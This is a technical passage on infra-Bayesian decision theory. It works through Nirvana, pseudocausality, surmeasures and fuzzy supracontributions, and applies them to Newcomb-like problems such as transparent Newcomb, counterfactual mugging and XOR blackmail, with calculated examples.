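N has to be larger when the agent may never get the chance to contradict a wrong prediction. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that pays averages $4,950 if Omega predicts it correctly. Murphy could instead choose the environment in which Omega predicts that the agent will refuse. The agent would then get nothing on heads, but on tails it would contradict the prediction by paying and go to Nirvana, for an average of N/2. Murphy gains nothing from this choice if N is at least 9,900.

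If the coin landed tails only 1% of the time, N would have to be at least 989,900. With N = 10,000, the policy of paying would guarantee only $100, although it would really earn $9,899 on average, so the agent would accept a sure $200 to skip the game. In general, a finite N preserves the true values if, for each wrong prediction, N multiplied by the chance of exposing it makes up for the reward the agent loses because of it.

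Kosoy and Appel consider a version in which Nirvana gives the highest ordinary reward in every later round. They find it mathematically cleaner, but it fails for some predictions about situations that are very unlikely or far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward that starts 50 rounds from now keeps only about 0.5% of its value.

### Removing Nirvana and putting it back

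Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis causal if it results from letting every policy interact with the same set of environments. A causal hypothesis may contain Nirvana. Despite the name, such a hypothesis doesn't make the agent reason like a causal decision theorist. For example, the set in the table above is causal and leads to one-boxing.

A pseudocausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana, and its sets may differ more freely between policies. A causal hypothesis becomes pseudocausal when every a-measure that gives Nirvana a positive probability is deleted from each policy's set. Murphy would never have picked these, so the policy's guaranteed value stays the same. In the running example, this removes the two infinite entries and leaves the belief function that copied the response map, with values of 10 and 1.

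The translation in the other direction adds the rule that Nirvana follows any departure from the actions in a history. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis and then deleting it gives back the original hypothesis. One can therefore work with belief functions directly, without Nirvana, or add Nirvana to get a set of ordinary environments. Mixing causal hypotheses into a prior can break one of the conditions they have to meet, so Kosoy and Appel delete Nirvana, mix the results and then restore it.

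This translation fails for policy-dependent problems in which a wrong prediction can keep the agent out of the only situation where its action could contradict that prediction.

### How Nirvana follows from conditioning on a policy

Appel later argued that Nirvana appears automatically when one works out what a description of the whole world implies for the agent. The description is a set of distributions over complete histories, which include the agent's own actions, and it does not take a policy as input. To find out how well a policy would do, the agent has to condition on following it, which excludes every history that the policy could not produce.

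Ordinary conditioning discards the excluded histories and scales up the probability of the rest. An agent that scores a set of distributions by its worst member must also assign a reward to the excluded histories. If that reward is 0, the lowest scores tend to come from distributions under which the agent would hardly ever follow the policy. If it is the highest possible reward, those distributions score well and Murphy doesn't choose them. The policy's score then depends mainly on distributions that make the policy likely, as it should when we ask about the policy's consequences.

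In the running example, the highest possible payoff is 11. Suppose the agent considers two histories possible and has no view about which is more likely.

| Possible history | Score if the agent one-boxes | Score if the agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Full box, agent one-boxes | 10 | 11 (excluded) |
| Empty box, agent two-boxes | 11 (excluded) | 1 |
| Worst case | 10 | 1 |

This is the Nirvana table with 11 in place of infinity. If excluded histories counted as 0, both policies would score 0 and the agent could not choose between them. When rewards have no upper limit, the excluded probability has infinite value. Appel explains the infinite value by treating an excluded history as a contradiction, which leaves Murphy no distribution to choose, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

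One can also condition on a single action at a time. A complete history is then treated as the agent's destiny. If the agent takes the next action in its destiny, it receives the next observation in that destiny. Any other action produces a contradiction, which again counts as the highest possible reward. Replacing the contradiction with an actual state that the agent values just as highly gives the original Nirvana construction.

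This works only if the description of the world leaves the agent's choice open. Suppose the description is instead a single distribution, with a 99% chance that the agent one-boxes and finds a full box and a 1% chance that it two-boxes and finds an empty one (also worked here). One-boxing scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 11 = 10.01. Two-boxing scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 10.90, almost all of it from the 99% probability that two-boxing rules out, which is counted at 11. The agent would therefore two-box because the description makes two-boxing unlikely, and it would find an empty box.

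Appel makes this point with a problem that troubles evidential decision theory. An agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for 0.5, but cosmic rays occasionally flip its decision and leave it with 0. An evidential agent that is nearly certain to go left treats going right as a sign of cosmic rays, so it goes left. The infra-Bayesian agent can use two distributions, one where it intends to go left and one where it intends to go right, each with a 0.1% chance of a flip. Going left then scores 0.4006 and going right scores 0.5005, so the agent goes right.

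### Missing probability instead of infinite reward

Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their original sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete. They suggest *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025), which models Newcomb-like problems without Nirvana. In this version, a wrong prediction makes probability disappear. It uses four definitions:

- A contribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, like a probability distribution, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction.
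- A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions. For every contribution in the set, it also contains all smaller ones, down to zero.
- A semi-environment takes a history and an action and returns a contribution over the next observation.
- A supra-POMDP extends the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees observations but not the underlying state. Each state and action lead to a supracontribution over the next state.

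The theory is "fuzzy" because a distribution can partially belong to a supracontribution. For a distribution μ, if the supracontribution contains 0.7μ but no larger multiple of μ, then μ belongs to it to degree 0.7.

Gelb uses losses between 0 and 1, so Murphy picks the contribution with the highest expected loss. Missing probability adds no loss, so it is as good for the agent as the best possible outcome. If utility is 1 minus the loss, a contribution with total probability s is the same as an a-measure with weight s and offset 1 − s (derived here), and the offset serves the same purpose as Nirvana.

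In Newcomb's problem, the state records the policy that the predictor expects. Murphy can choose any such policy at the start, and chooses again after each round. If the agent's action agrees with that policy, the agent receives the corresponding payoff. Otherwise, the total probability drops to zero.

For the running example, let the loss be 1 minus the payoff divided by 11. The expected losses are then as follows (worked here).

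| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 1/11 | 0 (no probability left) | 1/11 |
| Agent two-boxes | 0 (no probability left) | 10/11 | 10/11 |

The agent one-boxes. Converted back into payoffs, the losses are 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. The model assigns zero probability to an agent taking both boxes and finding them full, so we don't have to specify what happens in that case.

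The same calculation applies to every round of a repeated Newcomb's problem, so an agent with this hypothesis must learn to one-box for its regret to vanish. Regret here is the best value any policy can guarantee minus the value the agent's policy guarantees. In the running example, it is 0 for one-boxing and 9 for two-boxing, as with policy regret but not external regret.

In counterfactual mugging, only part of the probability can disappear. Gelb scales the losses so that receiving $10,000 counts as 0, receiving nothing as 0.99 and paying $100 as 1. An agent that pays when asked has an expected loss of 0.5 if Omega predicts it correctly. If Omega expects a refusal, half the probability disappears when the agent pays, and the other half has a loss of 0.99, so the expected loss is 0.495. Murphy therefore slightly prefers the correct prediction. The margin is narrow because missing probability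 counts the same as receiving $10,000, and in the earlier calculation Nirvana had to be worth at least $9,900. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of 0.99, so paying is better.

When the request comes only 1% of the time, Murphy would prefer to mispredict if there were just one round. Repetition makes this less attractive to him because an agent that always pays destroys 1% of the remaining probability in every mispredicted round. After 500 such rounds, less than 1% is left (calculated here). Gelb states a general theorem that, for pseudocausal problems, policies that are optimal in the supra-POMDP also become optimal in the original problem as the agent puts more weight on the distant future.

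### Is the answer put in by hand?

Some readers find Nirvana artificial because the modeller gives certain outcomes infinite value only so that Murphy will avoid them, and could have excluded those outcomes directly. On this view, the agent one-boxes because the modeller has excluded wrong predictions, and infra-Bayesianism adds nothing to the solution. A related complaint is that an evidential decision theorist who gives wrong predictions zero probability would also one-box.

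Kosoy replies that the infinite reward is unnecessary with more general objects. The transition probabilities can be zero when the agent departs from the prediction, as they are in Gelb's version. Appel's derivation gives another answer by obtaining the high reward from a rule for conditioning. However, that rule has to count excluded probability as the best possible outcome, and he chose it because the alternative gives bad results.

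The comparison with evidential decision theory holds for Newcomb's problem but not in general. In counterfactual mugging, an evidential agent that has seen tails refuses to pay, while the infra-Bayesian agent has chosen a policy of paying.

For a single round of Newcomb's problem, though, the critics are largely right. All the versions take the predictor's response to each policy as given. In performative prediction, a leader who knows the response map has the same information and also one-boxes, without Murphy or Nirvana.

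Kosoy's main defense is that Newcomb-like problems matter as tests for agents that learn. A standard reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the problem is pseudocausal. She adds that the theory describes what a good learner should achieve and isn't an algorithm. A learner could satisfy it by trying out whole policies until one works well, but she thinks the point is to exploit regularities in the environment. When she wrote this reply, nobody had proposed an efficient learning algorithm for models general enough to include counterfactual mugging, although she thought it very likely that one exists.

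## Pseudocausality and the Newcomb-like problems it leaves out

Kosoy's claim that an infra-Bayesian learner reaches the best reward in repeated Newcomb-like problems applies only if the problem is pseudocausal. This condition excludes some simple lending problems and a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes.

### The condition

Gelb describes a Newcomb-like problem with a function ν. It takes the agent's policy and the observations so far, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and a loss function scores the history that results. Each policy π therefore has its own distribution over histories, νπ, and an optimal policy is one with the lowest expected loss. The condition compares two sets:

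- supp(νπ) contains the histories that have a positive probability if the agent follows π.
- C(π\*) contains the histories in which every action is the one that π\* would take, whatever the observations are.

A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that, for every policy π,

if supp(νπ) ⊆ C(π\*), then π is also optimal.

Roughly, an agent in a pseudocausal problem can't lose anything because of what it would have done in situations that never arise. More precisely, if π\* acts the same way as π in every history that can occur when the agent follows π, then π can't do worse than π\*.

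The original Newcomb's problem meets the condition. It contains a single decision, which every agent faces, so any two different policies differ in a choice the agent actually makes.

### A full box that the agent never sees

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees whether the second box is full before it chooses. A perfect predictor fills this box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. With the running example's payoffs, such an agent finds the box full and earns 10. An agent that would two-box on seeing it full finds it empty, and earns 1 by two-boxing or 0 by one-boxing.

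The Nirvana construction gives the agent infinite reward for contradicting the prediction built into its environment. The values in the following table are calculated here with the running example's payoffs. Murphy must also assume what the agent would do with an empty box, and these values are for the case where his assumption is correct.

| If full | If empty | Real payoff | Murphy assumes one-boxing if full | Murphy assumes two-boxing if full | Worst case |
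|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0 | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The second policy really earns 10. Murphy falsely assumes that an agent following it would two-box on seeing a full box, so he shows the agent an empty one. The agent takes both boxes, as Murphy expected for an empty box. Because it never sees a full box, it can't contradict the false assumption by one-boxing, so it never reaches Nirvana.

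The agent is indifferent between the second and fourth policies, although the second earns 10 and the fourth earns 1, so it can choose the better one only by luck. This pair also violates the formal condition, because the fourth policy, always two-boxing, produces one history, an empty box followed by two-boxing, and the second policy would have acted identically in it. The first policy, which is also optimal, fails the condition against the third in the same way.

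Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller whom the driver expects not to pay never reaches town, and so can't prove the prediction wrong by paying.

Kosoy and Appel give a rule of thumb for recognizing such problems. With a perfect predictor, they arise when the agent has to make a good situation slightly worse to bring it about. For example, the hitchhiker pays after reaching safety, and the agent in transparent Newcomb gives up a payoff of 1 in front of a full box. The problems do not arise when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it.

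In another, harmless version of transparent Newcomb, the predictor leaves the box empty only if the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns 11. An agent with this policy never sees an empty box, but it earns 11 only because it would one-box if it did. The problem is still pseudocausal because the condition for pseudocausality concerns situations that never arise under the worse policy. An agent that two-boxes when the box is empty does find it empty, so the difference between its policy and the best one appears in its history.

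Kosoy and Appel's original condition on belief functions is stricter and would exclude this version too. It requires that if a distribution is possible under one policy, and a second policy would act the same way in every history the distribution allows, then the distribution is also possible under the second policy. Adding the missing distributions makes the harmless version satisfy this condition. The additions only give the two worse policies higher possible payoffs, so every policy's worst case stays the same (checked here for all four policies). In the first version, the added distributions include an empty box for agents that would have one-boxed, which lowers the worst case.

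### Letting the predictor make mistakes

The excluded version becomes pseudocausal if the predictor has some probability δ of mistakenly filling the box for an agent that would two-box on seeing it full. Murphy can still assume that the second policy would two-box in front of a full box, but the box is now full with probability δ, and when it is, the agent one-boxes and goes to Nirvana. With an infinite reward, any positive δ is enough to deter Murphy.

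If Nirvana is worth a finite amount N, the false assumption gives the agent

(1 − δ) · 1 + δN.

This is at least the real payoff of 10 if N ≥ 1 + 9/δ (derived here), so Nirvana must be worth more as mistakes become rarer.

| Probability of a mistake δ | Smallest N that preserves the real payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 901 |
| 0.001 | 9,001 |
| 0.000001 | 9,000,001 |

As in counterfactual mugging, an agent with a smaller Nirvana reward can make the right choice but undervalue it. Always two-boxing earns 1 + 10δ, so the agent prefers the second policy whenever N is above 11. But with δ = 0.01 and N = 100, that policy scores only 1.99.

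No finite N is large enough for every δ, and even an infinite reward fails when δ is exactly 0. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor makes mistakes but has no positive lower bound on how often. For every positive δ, Murphy's false assumption gives the agent infinite value. In the limit as δ goes to 0, Nirvana has probability 0 and the value drops to 1. Infra-Bayesian sets must be closed, so they contain this limit, and Murphy can choose it.

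Kosoy and Appel's remedy is the surmeasure, an ordinary measure plus a label marking each history that ends in Nirvana as possible or impossible. A history with probability 0 can still be marked possible, and then has an infinitesimal weight, written 0⁺. An infinitesimal chance of an infinite reward counts as infinite, so Murphy avoids it.

They also change how one measures distance. Two surmeasures that disagree about whether some Nirvana history is possible are at least γᵗ apart, however close their probabilities are. Here γ is a number below 1 and t is the length of the shortest history they disagree about. The environments with positive δ therefore approach a limit in which Nirvana is still possible, rather than the limit that harmed the agent.

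With surmeasures, any of Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses can be written as a set of environments, including those that aren't pseudocausal. However, the reward must then be infinite, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward is worth nothing. Kosoy has conceded that this variant might be contrived.

Another option is to keep the predictor perfect and make the agent explore. The agent forms an intention, but a coin occasionally makes it do the opposite, and the predictor knows how the coin will land. Suppose that Murphy assumes an intention to two-box in every situation. When the coin reverses the agent's action, the predictor expects one-boxing and fills the box. The agent sees a full box and intends to one-box, which contradicts the assumed intention even though the coin makes it take both boxes. Nirvana then depends on what the agent intended, so the modeller must let the environment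 check intentions.

### XOR blackmail

A problem with a perfect predictor can be pseudocausal even if the predictor decides which situations the agent faces. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay.

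An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, while a causal agent refuses, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has them. Refusing is the better policy here. The costs below follow from Gelb's figures, converted back into dollars, with vanished probability counted as zero cost.

| Policy | Chance of a letter | Average cost | Average cost if Murphy assumes the other policy |
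|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $10,990 | $0 |
| Refuse | 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Both kinds of owner lose an average of $10,000 to termites. The owner who pays also loses $1,000 in 99% of cases, in response to a letter he receives only because he would pay.

Murphy gains nothing by misrepresenting either policy. If he treats a payer as a refuser, the letter comes only when there are termites. Paying then contradicts his assumption, which eliminates the costly branch. If he treats a refuser as a payer, the letter comes only when there are no termites. Refusing eliminates that branch, but it would have cost nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore compares an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing, and refuses.

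The problem is pseudocausal because an owner who would pay receives the letter, so the histories of this worse policy include paying, which the best policy would never do. Refusing also fits the rule of thumb because it makes an unwelcome letter less likely.

According to Kosoy, ordinary reinforcement learning fails when XOR blackmail is repeated. If the blackmailer foresees the learner's actual answer, the learner loses $1,000 whenever it pays after a letter and $1,000,000 whenever it refuses. It therefore learns to pay, and loses an extra $990 per round on average.

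### Repeating a problem

In Gelb's version of the theory, the probability that vanishes after a contradicted prediction counts like a Nirvana worth 11 in the running example. That is not quite enough to settle noisy transparent Newcomb in one round, because two policies tie. With δ = 0.01 and losses rescaled as before (1 − payoff/11), the policy of always two-boxing and the policy of one-boxing only when the box is full both have a worst-case loss of 0.9.

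The two policies are no longer tied when the game is repeated. If Murphy makes the same false assumption in every round, each round removes another 1% of the remaining probability. After two rounds, the better policy's worst-case average loss is 0.891, while that of always two-boxing is still 0.9. When the game lasts more than 891 rounds, Murphy does best to predict the better policy correctly throughout (calculated here), and the policy's loss is then 1/11, which corresponds to the real payoff of 10.

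Gelb's theorem generalizes this to every pseudocausal problem with a fixed episode length and finitely many observations. The agent faces endless repetitions, and an episode k rounds ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ in its average loss. Let L\* be the lowest expected loss per episode that any policy achieves in the real problem. As γ approaches 1, two things happen:

- The lowest average loss that a policy can guarantee against Murphy approaches L\*.
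- Policies that come arbitrarily close to this guarantee also have an average loss approaching L\* in the real problem.

The guarantee can't be better than L\*, because Murphy can always predict the agent correctly. The proof that it is nearly as good uses an agent that follows π\* in every episode. Whenever Murphy's choice in an episode would raise the loss above L\*, some probability must vanish. If none vanished, every resulting history would be compatible with π\*, so by pseudocausality the policy Murphy assumed would also be optimal, with a loss of L\*.

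Murphy has only finitely many relevant choices per episode, so there is a number α below 1 that limits how much probability can survive a harmful one. If he makes m harmful choices, the average loss is at most αᵐ. It is also at most

1 − γᵐ + L\*γᵐ,

which is what the agent would lose if the first m episodes went as badly as possible and the rest had a loss of L\*. When m is large, the first limit is small. When m is small and γ is close to 1, the second limit is close to L\*. Murphy therefore can't do lasting damage with either few harmful choices or many.

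These two limits also show how patient an agent must be. The results below, calculated for this report, are for noisy transparent Newcomb with δ = 0.01 and α = 0.99.

| Discount factor γ | Average payoff the proof guarantees |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.3 |
| 0.999 | 8.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9.8 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 10 |

If mistakes were rarer, α would be closer to 1 and the agent would need to be even more patient. In the original transparent Newcomb, no probability vanishes and repetition doesn't help.

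### What the agent learns and what it already knows

The theorem concerns an agent that already has the right model. The supra-POMDP contains ν, so it specifies how the predictor responds to every policy, what each outcome is worth and when an episode ends. It leaves open only which policy the predictor expects in each episode. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that analyzing decision problems this way is "cheating, in a sense", because it doesn't show that an agent could discover the right hypothesis.

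In their theory, an agent learns a collection of hypotheses if its regret under each one approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Some collections can't be learned. For example, suppose that pressing a button causes permanent harm under one hypothesis, and never pressing it causes permanent harm under another. The agent can't find out which hypothesis is true without risking the harm.

If a learnable collection of hypotheses includes the model of a pseudocausal problem, an agent with a suitable prior arrives at the best policy for that problem, such as refusing to pay in XOR blackmail. The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes a learner with many hypotheses would need.

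### Does the method return only what the modeller put in?

Critics of the Nirvana construction can also use transparent Newcomb to argue that the modeller puts the answer in by hand. Seeing a full box proves to the agent that it one-boxes, and seeing an empty box proves that it two-boxes. The method can only reproduce these answers, whereas a solution would explain why the agent should be one that finds a full box.

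The table for transparent Newcomb supports most of this complaint. The method doesn't recommend one-boxing in front of a full box, because Murphy never shows the agent one and so both actions score the same. But this failure comes from describing the problem as a set of ordinary environments. A belief function that lists the real outcome of each policy ranks the policies correctly. Kosoy and Appel prove this for any single policy-dependent environment in which very late changes of policy have little effect on the present. Their result answers the charge that the method fails, but the charge of circularity remains because the modeller supplied the list of outcomes.

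Kosoy's main reply is that a learning agent shouldn't be expected to succeed here. A learner has to discard a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out. If Murphy's assumption is correct, a full box is impossible, so an agent that sees one should discard that hypothesis and act on its others. A policy that still followed the discarded hypothesis would conflict with learning, and she suspects that doing both is provably impossible. One critic answered that he expects learning agents to solve such problems despite this difficulty, but neither side has offered a proof.

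She also treats pseudocausality as part of a criterion of fairness. One can always invent a problem that penalizes a particular decision procedure, for instance by rewarding only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order. Failing such a problem doesn't count against a theory, so every theory needs a criterion for which problems are fair. Her criterion is stricter than the one that updateless decision theory is meant to satisfy. A theory's defenders can misuse such a criterion by dismissing every problem the theory fails as unfair, and Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't look unfair to most people.

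Kosoy later qualified her reply. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory she developed for agents inside the world they reason about, an agent would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of transparent Newcomb. The theory departs from updateless decision theory in other problems. Suppose the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent that meant to press A might not regard the version that pressed B as itself. It would then consider that version's choice unpredictable, and it might two-box.

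### What a response map can express

A response map has no such restriction and can specify that the box is full if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The table compares the formalisms on transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor.

| Formalism | What outcomes can depend on | Can it express the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Markov decision process | The state and the action taken | No |
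| Outcome performativity | The prediction made about each person | No |
| Response map D(θ) | The whole model | Yes |
| Newcomblike decision process | The state, the action and the whole policy | Yes |
| Decision-dependent ambiguity set | The decision | Yes, if the decision is a complete plan |
| Belief function | The whole policy | Yes |
| Set of environments with Nirvana | The action and Murphy's assumption | Only if the predictor sometimes errs |
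| The same set with surmeasures | The action and Murphy's assumption | Yes |

Being able to express the problem doesn't mean that a method will solve it. In an example worked here, an agent one-boxes with probability p on seeing a full box and always two-boxes on seeing an empty one. The predictor fills the box with probability p. The agent earns 11 − p with a full box and 1 with an empty one, for an average of

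p(11 − p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 10p − p².

This is highest at p = 1, so the performative optimum is to one-box whenever the box is full. Retraining instead treats the share of full boxes as fixed and moves p to 0, after which every box is empty. The new data contain no information about what to do with a full box, so every value of p fits them equally well. The retrained agent is therefore indifferent at the stable point, just as the infra-Bayesian agent is indifferent under Murphy.

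### What that freedom costs a learner

Pseudocausality, in the strict form that applies to belief functions, requires that if one policy can lead to some distribution of histories, so can any other policy that would have acted the same way in all of those histories. An unrestricted response map need not meet this condition, so the agent may learn nothing about one policy from data on another, even if the two behave identically in every recorded case.

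In an extreme example constructed for this report, a predictor pays a bonus only if the agent would answer 20 yes-or-no questions in one particular way, but never asks the questions. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers. A learner that knew only this much would have to deploy about 524,000 deterministic policies on average to find the right one, and every wrong policy would leave the same record. A response map can describe this problem, but pseudocausality excludes it.

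A problem can be pseudocausal and still be hard to learn. If the predictor occasionally asked each question, the problem would become pseudocausal, but a learner that didn't know the rewarded answers might still have to search through the same million policies. An assumption about the form of the map, such as the sensitivity limit that Jagadeesan and colleagues use or the linear response in Miller and colleagues' method, makes the search shorter.

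Some of the excluded problems are ordinary. In the earlier lending example, the applicant would raise their credit score from 590 to 600 to get a loan, but no further, so a bank that lends only from 620 sees a score of 590 and rejects it. With a cutoff of 600, the bank would also reject a score of 590. If lending to this applicant at 600 would be profitable, the higher cutoff is worse only because it would reject a score of 600, which the bank never sees under that cutoff. The problem therefore isn't pseudocausal (worked here). The applicant knows the bank's rule and so fills the role of the perfect predictor.

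The problem would become pseudocausal if a few applicants had a score of 600 for unrelated reasons, because a bank with the higher cutoff would then observably reject them. An infra-Bayesian agent that already knew how applicants respond could use these rejections to rule out Murphy's false assumption. A bank that has to learn the response map would gain less, because its records would include people with a score of 600 but still not show how many others would raise their scores if the cutoff fell. To find out, the bank has to try the lower cutoff or learn from some other source what it costs applicants to change their scores.

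## Whether the optimizers behave updatelessly

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks an agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and on heads it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays even when it knows that the coin landed tails. An agent that knows exactly how its environment responds to every policy can still refuse, because it may recalculate after seeing how the coin landed.

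### Counterfactual mugging as performative prediction

Let θ be the probability that the agent pays when asked. Omega reads the policy and, on heads, hands over the $10,000 with probability θ. The average payoff, worked here like the other calculations for this problem, is

V(θ) = ½ · 10,000θ − ½ · 100θ = 4,950θ.

The performative optimum is therefore to pay every time. This holds even if Omega is imperfect, as long as it predicts correctly with a probability α above 0.505.

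To find the stable point, let the deployed policy θ determine how often Omega pays on heads, and let a candidate policy θ′ determine how often the agent pays on tails. The expected payoff is 5,000θ − 50θ′, which is highest at θ′ = 0 for every θ. The only stable point is therefore θ = 0, where the agent always refuses to pay and earns nothing.

If the designer computes the risk only on cases where the coin fell tails, the payoff is −100θ, so the performative optimum also refuses to pay. Letting Omega's behavior vary with the policy makes no difference here, because Omega rewards the policy only on heads.

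| | Omega's behavior held fixed | Omega's behavior varies with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both sides of the coin | 5,000θ − 50θ′: refuse | 4,950θ: pay |
| Average over tails only | −100θ′: refuse | −100θ: refuse |

A designer could end up in the bottom row by accident. The agent makes no decision when the coin lands heads, so a log of its decisions would contain only cases where it landed tails. In a more ordinary example constructed for this report, a drought will hit one of two farms at random, and each farmer will share water only with a neighbor who would have done the same. A farmer who judges sharing by the cases in which the neighbor asked for water would find that it always leaves them with less water.

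In performative reinforcement learning, the same choice is about when an episode starts. Chen and Huang define the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected reward when the initial state is drawn from a given distribution. The optimal policy is therefore to pay if episodes start before the toss, but to refuse if they start with Omega's request.

A designer who averages over both sides of the coin also has to keep the policy fixed after the coin lands. An agent that optimizes again after seeing tails, considering only the outcomes still possible, moves to the bottom row and refuses. The performative optimum is therefore updateless only if something prevents this recalculation, such as the leader's commitment in a Stackelberg game.

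### The infra-Bayesian update

An infra-Bayesian agent can recalculate after seeing tails and still pay. Its beliefs consist of a-measures (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is an offset. Aryal and colleagues give the update after an observation L as

(λμ, b) ↦ (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L equals 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the utility of a history. The term λμL keeps the probability of the histories that agree with the observation, without scaling it back up to 1, and λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected utility of the histories that the observation ruled out. A Bayesian agent discards this utility, but the infra-Bayesian agent adds it to the offset.

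Take the policy of paying, with a weight of 1 and an offset of 0 before the toss. When the coin lands tails, the heads branch leaves the measure and adds ½ · 10,000 = 5,000 to the offset. The tails branch keeps its probability of ½. Paying is therefore worth

½ · (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950.

A policy of refusing earns nothing in the heads branch, so the offset stays at 0 and refusing is worth 0. The agent therefore pays. A Bayesian agent would drop the heads branch and scale the tails branch up to probability 1, making paying worth −100 and refusing worth 0.

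For the agent to pay, the offset that keeps the value of the heads branch has to depend on the policy. If both options had an offset of 5,000, paying would be worth 4,950 and refusing 5,000, so the agent would refuse. A belief function makes the offset depend on the policy by giving each policy its own set of a-measures. In the version with Nirvana (the infinite reward for contradicting a prediction), both policies face the same two environments, and the dependence comes from Murphy's choice between them. After tails, the values are as follows.

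| | Omega expects payment (weight ½, offset 5,000) | Omega expects refusal (weight ½, offset 0) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 4,950 | ∞ | 4,950 |
| Agent refuses | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

The update ends with a renormalization, which shifts and rescales all values so that a utility of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere is worth 1. Kosoy and Appel apply the same shift and scale to all policies, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Normalizing each policy separately would subtract 5,000 from the value of paying and nothing from the value of refusing, then double both results. Paying would then be worth −100 and refusing 0, as in the Bayesian update, so the agent would refuse.

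### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it ranks its remaining options as it would have ranked them at the start. Kosoy and Appel prove that their update has this property. Fix what the agent would do after every other observation. Then, for each way of continuing after this one,

value at the start = C + P · (value after the update),

where C and P are the same for every continuation and P is positive. A continuation that looks better after the update therefore also looked better before it.

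Bayesian agents are dynamically consistent in ordinary environments because what they do after a coin lands tails affects only the tails term of their expected utility. In counterfactual mugging, that action also affects the heads term, so dropping the heads term after seeing tails can reverse the agent's ranking of actions.

An agent that plans for the worst case can become inconsistent even without a predictor, as a standard urn example shows (worked here). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent bets on red or black, and wins if the ball drawn is either that color or yellow. Betting on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, while betting on red is only guaranteed to win with a probability of at least 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

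The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each possible distribution by Bayes' rule, the probability of red is at least 1/3, but the probability of black could be 0, so it switches to betting on red. The infra-Bayesian update instead moves the chance of having won on yellow into the offset. If n balls are black, betting on black is worth n/90 + (60 − n)/90 = 2/3. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + (60 − n)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets on black.

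In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that an earlier paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler contains an equivalent update rule, expressed as orderings over policies instead of sets of a-measures. She considers the mathematical form, the connection to reinforcement learning and the application to Newcomb-like problems to be new. She says that in Newcomb-like problems the agent behaves more or less as recommended by functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory.

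To be consistent in this way, the agent must track what it would have done and received in situations it knows didn't occur. Kosoy and Appel treat complete knowledge of this kind as a theoretical standard that real agents don't meet.

### A causal agent that pays after seeing tails

The approach of Cooper and colleagues gives a causal agent a reason to pay without an offset. Suppose that on heads, Omega decides whether to pay by simulating the agent and showing the simulation a coin that has landed tails. An agent that sees tails then can't tell whether it is the real agent on tails or the simulation on heads. With equal credence in each, paying gains

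½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = 4,950

(the application to this problem is worked here). The agent updates on everything it sees, but seeing tails doesn't rule out heads.

In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues extend their method to problems with several possible observations by applying it to each observation separately while holding the rest of the policy fixed. If the environment's response is differentiable, every policy that is best when judged from the starting point passes their test. Other policies can pass too, because a policy passes if no small change at a single observation would raise the average payoff. An agent could therefore settle on a local optimum. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff is linear in θ, so paying is the only policy that passes.

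### Would a Bayesian who chooses a policy in advance do as well?

On AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also presents it as optimal in problems where causal and evidential decision theory fail. But a Bayesian agent can also choose its whole policy before observing anything. It would assign one distribution to each policy, calculate 4,950θ and pay, without Murphy or offsets. Choosing a policy in advance is therefore enough when the response map is known.

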